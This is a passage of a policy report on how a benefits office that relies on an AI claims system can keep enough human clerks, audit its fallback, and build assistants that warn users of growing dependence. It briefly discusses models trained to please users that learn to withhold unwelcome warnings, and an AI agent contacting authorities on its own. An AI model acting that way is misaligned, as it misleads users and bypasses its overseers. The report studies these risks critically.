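The office should therefore spread its weekly check of 400 refusals over five days, at 80 a day, and order a reversal if more than eight are wrong on any day. This would catch the second fault on its first day more than 98% of the time. Shelby concedes that drift is harder to monitor when a firm uses a model through an outside provider, which may change the version without notice. But the office can check the model's decisions without seeing inside it.

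### Reliable systems and services that survive

Shelby divides the rules that affect AI into two kinds. Rules on trustworthy AI concern whether a system is fit to be relied on, and treat harm, bias and opacity as failures. Rules on operational resilience concern whether the service survives when the system isn't fit to be relied on, and treat intolerable disruption as the failure. A supplier is mainly a source of documents under the trustworthiness rules, and a possible single point of failure under the resilience rules.

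An organisation can satisfy the first kind of rule and fail the second. Even if the benefits office's system were accurate, fair, well documented and closely supervised, the office would still have only 40 clerks. Shelby adds that different teams usually handle the two kinds of rules and rarely share a register of AI systems, so a firm may check a model for bias without asking what would happen if the model disappeared.

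Shelby offers no survey to show how common this is. The division is also less strict than it sounds, since the EU's AI Act mentions backup plans and NIST's voluntary guidance suggests reviewing them. Still, it is a useful warning that an office could easily show its ministry a certificate of the first kind as evidence of the second.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. To be certified, the office would have to assess the risks of its AI system, and a careful assessment would include the risk of losing the system. But the certificate covers how the office governs AI, not whether 60 clerks could decide 3,000 claims without the system.

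SOC 2 is a type of American audit report on service providers, based on criteria from the AICPA, an accountants' body. The optional availability criteria cover whether the provider monitors its capacity, maintains backups and recovery systems, and tests its recovery procedures. A Type 1 report assesses the design of these controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also assesses how well they worked over a period. The office should ask its provider for a Type 2 report that includes availability, but even a perfect report would only be evidence about the provider's ability to restore its own system. It wouldn't cover the office's clerks, a price rise or a court order.

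The UK's operational resilience rules come closer to the office's clause, though they apply only to financial firms. A bank must identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption it could tolerate. It must also map what each service depends on and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. These obligations have applied in full since 2025. A bank could meet them with a second AI provider, so they don't always require people who can do the work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has pointed firms to examples of manual workarounds, but these add no new requirements.

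| Standard or rules | What they cover | Fallback | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 22301 | Continuity of the services the organisation includes | Enough to reach the organisation's own minimum | Exercises using suitable scenarios |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Depends on the organisation's risk assessment | Monitoring and internal audit |
| SOC 2 availability | A provider's own system | The provider's backups and recovery systems | The provider tests its recovery procedures |
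| UK operational resilience rules | Important services of financial firms | Enough to stay within the impact tolerance | Severe but plausible scenarios |

### What supervisors said in 2026

The clearest demand for fallbacks came from APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension trustees. On 30 April it warned that their assurance and resilience practices were not keeping pace with their use of AI. In a letter to the industry that day, it wrote that where AI supports critical operations, "credible fallback processes are required" (APRA). In passages quoted by Charltons Quantum, APRA describes companies that relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI and showed little evidence of having tested a way to leave. It also found weaknesses in how companies retire AI systems.

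The word "credible" is open to argument, and an auditor would need something like the office's clause to settle it. *APRA's AI letter*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz, warns that companies are open to criticism if they extend their existing frameworks to AI without rethinking the assumptions behind them. It wouldn't be enough for the benefits office to add its AI system to a list of computers that need backups. Sparke Helmore's *APRA's call to action on AI governance* adds that contracts should allow customers to audit AI services, a right the office could include in its exit terms.

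British supervisors have mostly addressed AI through cyber security. On 15 May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. It created no new requirements but indicated how the FCA expects firms to apply existing ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK regime was not designed with generative AI in mind, and that the FCA chose to publish examples of good and poor practice instead of writing new rules.

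In November, the FCA, the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) proposed guidance on cyber resilience, again without new rules. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. The PRA's chief executive said the regulator would give resilience materially greater weight in its supervision (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026)).

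The November proposals raise a problem that also applies to reversals. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) points out that a firm may have to take systems offline to contain an attack, which could push an important service outside its impact tolerance. If an attacker took control of the claims agent, the director would have to switch it off. This would protect claimants' data, but with only 40 clerks, urgent claims would go unanswered.

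### An audit the office could fail

An organisation doesn't need a certificate to show that it follows ISO 22301. ISO also lets it declare this itself, or ask an interested party such as a customer to confirm it. The ministry could therefore commission its own audit of the benefits office, which would prevent the director from choosing the auditor. The audit might have five parts:

1. *Date.* The auditor picks a working day at random and tells nobody in advance, not even the director. The office's usual rules on postponing a test apply.
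2. *Rosters.* The auditor compares the list of fallback clerks with payroll, login records and recent manual claims. Suppose the list has 67 names, but three people have left and nine have hardly decided a claim without AI in the last 90 days. That leaves 55 clerks. With a tenth of them away, about 50 would be at work, enough for only 2,500 urgent claims.
3. *Reversal test.* The auditor watches the office work without the AI system for two days and takes the number of decisions directly from the claims database. She also checks that nobody has borrowed staff from another team.
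4. *Manual claims.* She takes a random sample of claims that clerks decided by hand, including some from ordinary days. An experienced clerk from another office decides them again without seeing the first answers. The auditor follows some approved claims through to the bank payment.
5. *Export.* She asks staff to load that day's data onto a computer with no connection to the provider. She then picks 50 open claims and asks a clerk to find the original documents and handover note for each.

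The office fails if it falls short on any of these. For example, it might pass the two-day test because unusually few clerks were on leave, but still fail on its rosters.

The auditor should use a larger sample of manual claims than the office uses in its own tests. If clerks get 7% of claims wrong, they will still meet the 95% standard about 29% of the time in a sample of 100, but only about 7% of the time in a sample of 400. The export check also relies on a sample, so even if the clerk finds all 50 claims, as many as 6% of the open claims could be missing.

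Failing the audit has to have consequences. The ministry could give the office 90 days to fix the problem before a second unannounced audit, and forbid it to cut claims staff or give the AI system new tasks in the meantime.

Between audits, the office should keep:

- each reversal order, with the time and the name of the person who gave it;
- daily rosters, and the login records that confirm them;
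- for each manual claim, who decided it, when, from which documents, and whether any AI tool was available;
- the second opinions on sampled claims;
- the time of the first payment in each test, and every request to the provider for help;
- the date of each export, and the result of loading it elsewhere;
- all failed, shortened and postponed tests, with the reasons;
- changes to the model, software, staff and benefit rules since the last audit;
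- each repair, and the test that showed it had worked.

Most of this evidence consists of records of what happened, such as a bank entry showing that a clerk paid a claim by hand. A written procedure for doing so shows only what the office intends. The office should store all of the evidence outside the provider's system, so that a dispute with the provider can't cut off access to it.

### What existing audits make easier

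If the benefits office uses an established standard, it does not have to invent an audit and persuade others to accept it. The Business Continuity Institute's *APRA Urges Stronger Oversight as AI Risks Outpace Controls* reports that operational resilience is firmly established in many organisations. These organisations already have auditors, contracts that require continuity plans, and managers who expect to explain a failed exercise. If two auditors spent five days at the office for €1,000 a day each, the visit would cost €10,000, compared with up to €1.62 million a year for the extra clerks.

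The scope rules can also help. According to ISOQAR, if the office puts the claims service in scope, everything the service depends on is in scope too, even if the scope statement doesn't mention it. The office therefore couldn't leave out the AI provider.

But the office could leave out claims altogether, because the standard can apply to part of an organisation. It might get a certificate that covers only its payroll department. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore read the scope statement first.

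A more serious weakness is that the office sets its own minimum. ISO describes the standard as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet "its own business continuity needs and obligations". ISO's guidance on impact analysis (ISO, 2021) doesn't prescribe a uniform process either. If the law set no minimum, the office could lower its own from 3,000 urgent claims a day to 2,000 and pass with 40 clerks, though no claimant would be better off. The ministry should set the minimum, preferably after hearing from claimants.

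An organisation can also have documented plans without the ability to carry them out. BSI's *ISO 22301 Business Continuity Management*, a guide to the standard's earlier edition, describes certification as a two-stage process. Auditors typically review documents first and then visit to see whether staff follow them. The standard requires exercises, but a certified organisation may rehearse a flood every year and never practise withdrawing its AI system. The people who run the service also tend to choose the scenario.

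Newer standards may put more weight on results. Resilience First (2026) reports that a draft revision of ISO 22316, a guideline on organisational resilience, includes measured outcomes, thresholds and explicit stress tests. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 22301. Comments on its draft closed on 10 May 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

### Whether certification improves continuity

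There is little evidence that certified organisations cope better with disruptions. BSI, which sells certification, asked its clients how they had benefited from ISO 22301. It reports that 82% said it helped them manage risk, 72% said it helped protect the business, and 56% said it increased their competitive edge. These figures reflect the opinions of customers who had already paid for the standard, and they don't measure how long anyone took to recover from a disruption.

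BSI also states, without naming a source, that 80% of organisations without adequate continuity plans don't survive a significant disruption. Even if correct, the figure would not show whether certification helps, since an organisation can have an adequate plan without a certificate.

A fair study would compare certified and uncertified organisations during the same disruption, such as the September 2026 outage, which hit thousands of customers at once. But well-run organisations may be more likely to seek certification, and would have recovered faster anyway. A ministry with 60 benefits offices could avoid this problem by auditing a random half of them in the first year, then running the same reversal test at all 60. Until someone does this, a certificate is weak evidence that an office could manage without AI, much weaker than the result of an unannounced test.

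### Ending AI use for good

Continuity plans usually end with a return to normal. BSI describes documented procedures for moving from temporary measures back to normal business, and ISO's (2018) guidance on managing staff through an incident ends with supporting them after business returns to normal. For an office that normally uses AI, the obvious way to recover is to switch the system back on.

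A principal may instead want to stop using AI permanently, perhaps because the system treats some claimants unfairly or because voters want people to make these decisions. ISO defines a disruption as an incident that causes an unplanned fall in service, so a deliberate decision to stop may not count as one. The standard allows a plan for stopping permanently, since its aim is to restore the service and the organisation chooses the technology, but an auditor may never ask for one.

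The office's 60 clerks are enough for an emergency but not for a permanent exit, which would take 200. If the office switched the system off and hired the other 140 evenly over 18 months, about 1.3 million non-urgent claims would pile up before the last recruit started. If the system kept running during those 18 months, the office could add about eight clerks a month and move 400 claims a day from the system to each new group, with no new backlog. A court order might not allow this gradual handover, but a change of policy usually would.

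The auditor should therefore ask for a second plan that covers how the office would stop using AI permanently, and test the part that takes longest. She could check whether a training course for claims clerks still exists, how many recruits the course can take at once, and whether the office still has enough experienced clerks to teach them.

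## Building assistants that warn of growing dependence

The benefits office's indicators and audits show whether it has enough clerks who can work without AI. The clerks use AI every working day, so the software could also record how much each one relies on it and warn her when her ability starts to decline.

### How the assistant could work

Suppose the office adds this function to the program that clerks use to read claims. It would have five steps:

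1. *Record what the clerk hands over.* For each claim, the program notes whether she or the AI system gathered the evidence, chose the rule and proposed the decision.
2. *Estimate what she can do alone.* It measures her speed and accuracy on claims she decided without AI.
3. *Look for a trend.* It compares these results with her earlier ones and with those of clerks who use AI less.
4. *Warn her.* The message names the skill and gives the evidence, for example that her unaided housing claims now take 13 minutes instead of ten.
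5. *Offer a remedy.* She decides 20 housing claims alone, gets feedback on each, and later takes a short test. At her usual pace, the 20 claims take about three hours.

The second step is the hardest because usage logs don't show what a person can do without AI. A clerk who accepts every draft might be able to decide the same claims herself, and editing every draft doesn't show that a clerk could work without them. But each of the office's clerks already decides about 17 practice claims a day, or about 350 a month, before seeing the system's answer. Over a month, a clerk who is right 95% of the time will make 17 or 18 errors and one who is right 90% of the time will make about 35, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Working without AI only ten times a year provides almost no evidence of what a person can do alone.

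The program also needs an independent way to tell which decisions are right. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vicente and colleagues trained medical students on a diagnostic task, some of them with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of difficult case. These students kept making the AI's error after they lost access to it. A clerk who has learned the system's mistakes will agree with it when it makes them, so a colleague who only settles disagreements will never see those claims. The office should have someone recheck a sample of the claims on which the clerk and the system agree.

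### Telling a lost skill from a missing tool

Any clerk will decide fewer claims when she loses a useful tool, even if her own ability hasn't changed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues separate the two with the idea of a "residual human state", which is what a person carries forward after working with AI, including her skill, judgement, biases and tendency to rely on it. They measure the effect of AI use by comparing two histories:

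effect of AI use = later state after this history − later state after another history

The other history could involve no AI or a different way of using it. Suppose a clerk decides 100 claims a day with AI drafts and 42 without them, and that a year ago she decided 50 without them. Over the same year, similar clerks who worked by hand slipped from 50 to 48, perhaps because the benefit rules became more complicated. Withdrawing the AI lowers her output by 58 claims a day, mostly because she loses the tool's help. Her unaided pace has dropped by eight claims a day, and she would probably have lost two of those anyway, so the year of AI use reduced it by about six.

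Changes in the comparison group can also mislead. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study by Corbett and Tangen in which a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions about psychology. Immediately afterwards, their belief in the misconception was 37 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than that of people who had a neutral chat. Two months later the gap was 21 points. The effect seems to have faded by 16 points, but about ten of those points arose because belief in the neutral group fell without any correction. This breakdown assumes that people who dropped out resembled those who stayed.

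If a clerk's colleagues improve, a program that reports only the gap between her performance and theirs could make her appear to be getting worse. It should show her both trends.

### Which kinds of dependence need a warning

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose "governable dependence" rather than complete self-reliance. This is dependence that people can observe, that suits the user's role, and that preserves the abilities the user still needs. They don't specify which abilities those are.

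Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They wouldn't call her disempowered, because in their account losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values.

A person can decide for herself whether to lose a skill that only she relies on. If she would be happy never to write another spreadsheet formula, and still thinks so after learning what she would lose, she doesn't need a warning. But claimants depend on a clerk's ability to decide an urgent housing claim, so neither the clerk's willingness to lose it nor the director's should settle the matter.

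It is harder to say which skills a clerk needs to oversee the system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers when a person should defer to an AI system that is more reliable than she is. One view is that she should replace her own judgement with its answer, because mixing the two would make her less accurate. Lange proposes that she defer by default but hold back in four situations. In the benefits office, they might look like this:

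| When to hold back | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable | A claim for a newly created benefit |
| The system seems biased or keeps making the same error | A run of wrong refusals for disabled claimants |
| An equally reliable person or system disagrees | A second provider's model would approve the claim |
| She has evidence that the system probably didn't consider | The claimant has just phoned to say she is being evicted |

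A clerk who can't recognise these situations can't supervise the system. The office could plant examples of each among her claims, and the assistant could warn her if she starts to miss them.

Lange also argues that weighing the AI's answer against one's own reasons helps preserve expertise. The rule itself may not have this effect. If the four situations are rare, a clerk who follows the rule will defer almost every time and get little practice.

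### Signs of dependence in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful reliance in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and a co-author, McCain, worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's rating, which is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

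Researchers rated whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. The risk of distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

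The researchers also rated reliance itself. At the severe level, the user can't function without the AI. Some people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some worried about reaching their message limit. More than one conversation in 10,000 reached this level.

These figures count conversations, so one person may appear several times. For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't say whether any user was becoming more dependent, which is what a warning system has to detect. They suggest that assistants could periodically check in with users, but they haven't tested this.

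### Whether assistants support learning when asked

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 models responded to simulated users. It uses 500 messages for each of six behaviours, two of which directly concern dependence. OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers.

In the learning tests, the user asks for help working something out without being told the answer. The models scored 33.5% on average, and most explained the steps and then gave the answer anyway. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0%, and GPT-5 scored 42.9%. In the decision tests, the user asks the model to make an important life decision for her. The average was 39.2%, because models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a choice.

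The scoring is reasonable but subjective. When 468 people assessed a sample of the answers, o3's scores agreed with their average better than individual people's scores did. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the scores may be out of date. Each test consists of a single message, so the tests don't show whether a model would detect dependence that grows over months.

A higher score isn't always better for the user. In the decision tests, the user explains why she wants the model to decide, so a model that refuses overrides her wishes. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

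In another set of tests, users asked models to take on a close personal or professional relationship with them, such as boyfriend or financial adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored about 89% to 94% for keeping their distance, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. A new version of a model can lose a behaviour the older one had, so an office that plans to rely on warnings should check that they still appear after every update.

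This check is still needed when developers publish rules for their models. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic uses a written description of Claude's intended values and behaviour in training, but *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic wrote the document for general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, combines broad values with explicit rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document, so a rule the office likes today may change. If the office wants warnings, it should require them in its contract.

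### Whether help can be designed to preserve skill

Two experiments that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed show why an assistant should measure unaided work. Both experiments varied the kind of help people received from AI and then tested the same people without it.

In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that guided them, or without AI, and then took an exam without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, but its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI (a difference of −0.4 points, 95% confidence interval −4.2 to 3.3). The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 14 points and seemed to lower exam scores by 5. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that the apparent drop in exam scores was not statistically reliable, because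 the experiment involved only 44 classrooms.

A student who judged her ability by her practice score would have been badly misled. But the students took the exam within minutes of practising, so the experiment doesn't measure how a skill changes over months.

Cabitza and Vicente gave 289 medical students different kinds of AI help with a diagnostic task. One group received only the AI's advice, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students then worked alone on cases that depended on a rule nobody had told them. The feedback group's accuracy on these cases was about 8 percentage points higher than the advice group's and about 10 points higher than the confidence group's. The correct answer was "positive" in all these cases, so the feedback may have taught students the rule or just made them readier to answer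 "positive".

This modestly supports including feedback in the remedy. But neither experiment included a warning, and a warning preserves a skill only if the person acts on it. The office could test this by giving warnings to a random half of its 60 clerks and measuring everyone's unaided speed six months later. If clerks' speeds typically differ from the average by about six claims a day, the trial could reliably detect an effect of four or five claims. Detecting a smaller effect would require several offices.

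### Most warnings could be false

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users and 5% of them are losing a skill they need. Its detector catches 80% of these users and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Warned | Not warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a needed skill | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Not losing one | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 13,500 | 86,500 | 100,000 |

Only 4,000 of the 13,500 warnings are right, or about 30%. Most are wrong because people without the problem outnumber people with it 19 to 1, so even a fairly small error rate produces many false warnings. For at least half of the warnings to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 4% of the people without the problem.

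Repeating the check produces more false warnings. If the assistant checked everybody monthly and its errors were independent, 72% of people with no problem would get at least one false warning within a year. In practice, it might flag the same people repeatedly because they have unusual but harmless habits. They would soon learn to ignore its warnings, much as people who receive too many approval requests stop reading them.

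When the detector flags someone, the assistant could offer a short unaided test and warn only those who fail. Suppose the test catches 90% of the people who are losing the skill and wrongly fails 10% of the others, independently of the detector's mistakes. The assistant would then send 3,600 correct warnings and 950 false ones, so 79% would be right. But it would miss 1,400 of the 5,000 people who are losing the skill, instead of 1,000.

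A warning is also more likely to be right in a group where the problem is common. If 40% of the office's 60 clerks were losing a needed skill, about 19 of every 23 warnings from the original detector would be right. But an office this small can test every clerk instead of guessing from usage patterns.

### Conflicts of interest and surveillance

A provider that charges by use earns less when a customer does a task herself, so it has little reason to encourage her to do so. User ratings may give it another reason not to. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment.

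Users gave well below-average ratings when there was evidence that they had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. Those who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't realised the beliefs were false. Training a model only to please users could therefore teach it not to give unwelcome warnings.

The effect on actual training may be weaker. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which help train Claude by predicting what people will like. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers this model preferred did not substantially change the rate of disempowering responses. This is better than encouraging dependence, but it doesn't prevent it.

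The benefits office could avoid the conflict by running the monitor itself. The monitor only has to record who did each step and compare unaided results over time, so it doesn't need an advanced AI model.

But a manager could use the same records to decide whom to dismiss. If clerks expect this, they may choose easy practice claims or secretly ask another chatbot for help, and the monitor will wrongly show that they are in good practice. It would be better to send individual results only to the clerk and her trainer, and to forbid their use in discipline. The head of claims would see only how many clerks meet the standard. The auditor would still need names to check the records, and in a team of six a manager could probably guess who had failed.

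The privacy problem is different for consumers because an assistant can't detect growing dependence without linking a person's conversations over months, which Sharma and colleagues avoided doing. The assistant should therefore monitor only people who ask it to, and it could store a count of the tasks they delegate instead of their conversations.

Even a well-run monitor creates a new kind of dependence if people take the absence of a warning as proof that they have kept their skills. In the example above, the detector misses 1,000 people who are losing a skill. If the provider runs the monitor and goes bankrupt, the office will lose the warnings just when it needs its clerks' skills. Clerks should therefore do their scheduled practice whether or not the assistant has warned them, and use its warnings to decide what extra practice they need.

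### When someone has chosen to depend on AI

Suppose a shop owner lets an assistant do her bookkeeping. It tells her that she now makes mistakes in half the accounts she tries to prepare alone, and that she would need an accountant if the service closed. She replies that she hates bookkeeping and would gladly pay one. The assistant should accept this and stop warning her. It would be paternalistic to continue, or to withhold answers to make her practise. Sharma and colleagues also don't regard deferring to someone else as harmful in itself, and note that adults sometimes choose to do so.

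A user's choice is informed only if she knows what she would lose, so ticking a box when she installs the software isn't enough. The assistant could raise the subject again if her situation changes, for example if the price triples or she starts keeping accounts for a charity. Otherwise an annual reminder that she can change her mind would probably do.

The timing of a warning matters too. Sharma and colleagues argue that when a user is in acute crisis, her immediate safety should take priority over supporting her independence. An assistant shouldn't respond to someone in danger by warning her that she relies on it too much.

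A claims clerk can't make the shop owner's choice on behalf of claimants. If she no longer wants to decide claims by hand, she can decline to practice, but the office can no longer count her among the 60 clerks who can do it. The assistant has to make sure that count is correct, but it doesn't have to keep pressing her.

### Whom to warn in an organisation

The benefits office is the system's principal, but a warning has to go to particular people, and they have different powers and interests. Clerks can practise but can't hire anyone, and the director, who can, may prefer to save the money. The ministry can insist on the service floor but doesn't see the daily figures.

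The office could therefore arrange for different people to receive different warnings:

| What the monitor finds | Who receives the warning | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk's unaided work is getting worse | The clerk and her trainer | Arrange practice and a new test |
| Fewer than 67 clerks are in practice | The head of claims and the director | Train or hire more clerks |
| The shortage lasts more than 30 days | The independent reviewer and the ministry | Order a test and stop further staff cuts |

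The threshold of 67 allows for a tenth of the clerks to be away. The director and the ministry should agree on the recipients in writing beforehand. The program can then send the third warning without needing the director's permission. An AI agent shouldn't decide for itself to contact the ministry, because it could be wrong about the shortage or disclose claimants' data.

The office needs its own indicators as well as warnings about individuals. If ten of the 67 clerks retired and the other 57 stayed in perfect practice, no clerk would get a warning about her skills, but the office couldn't meet its service floor.
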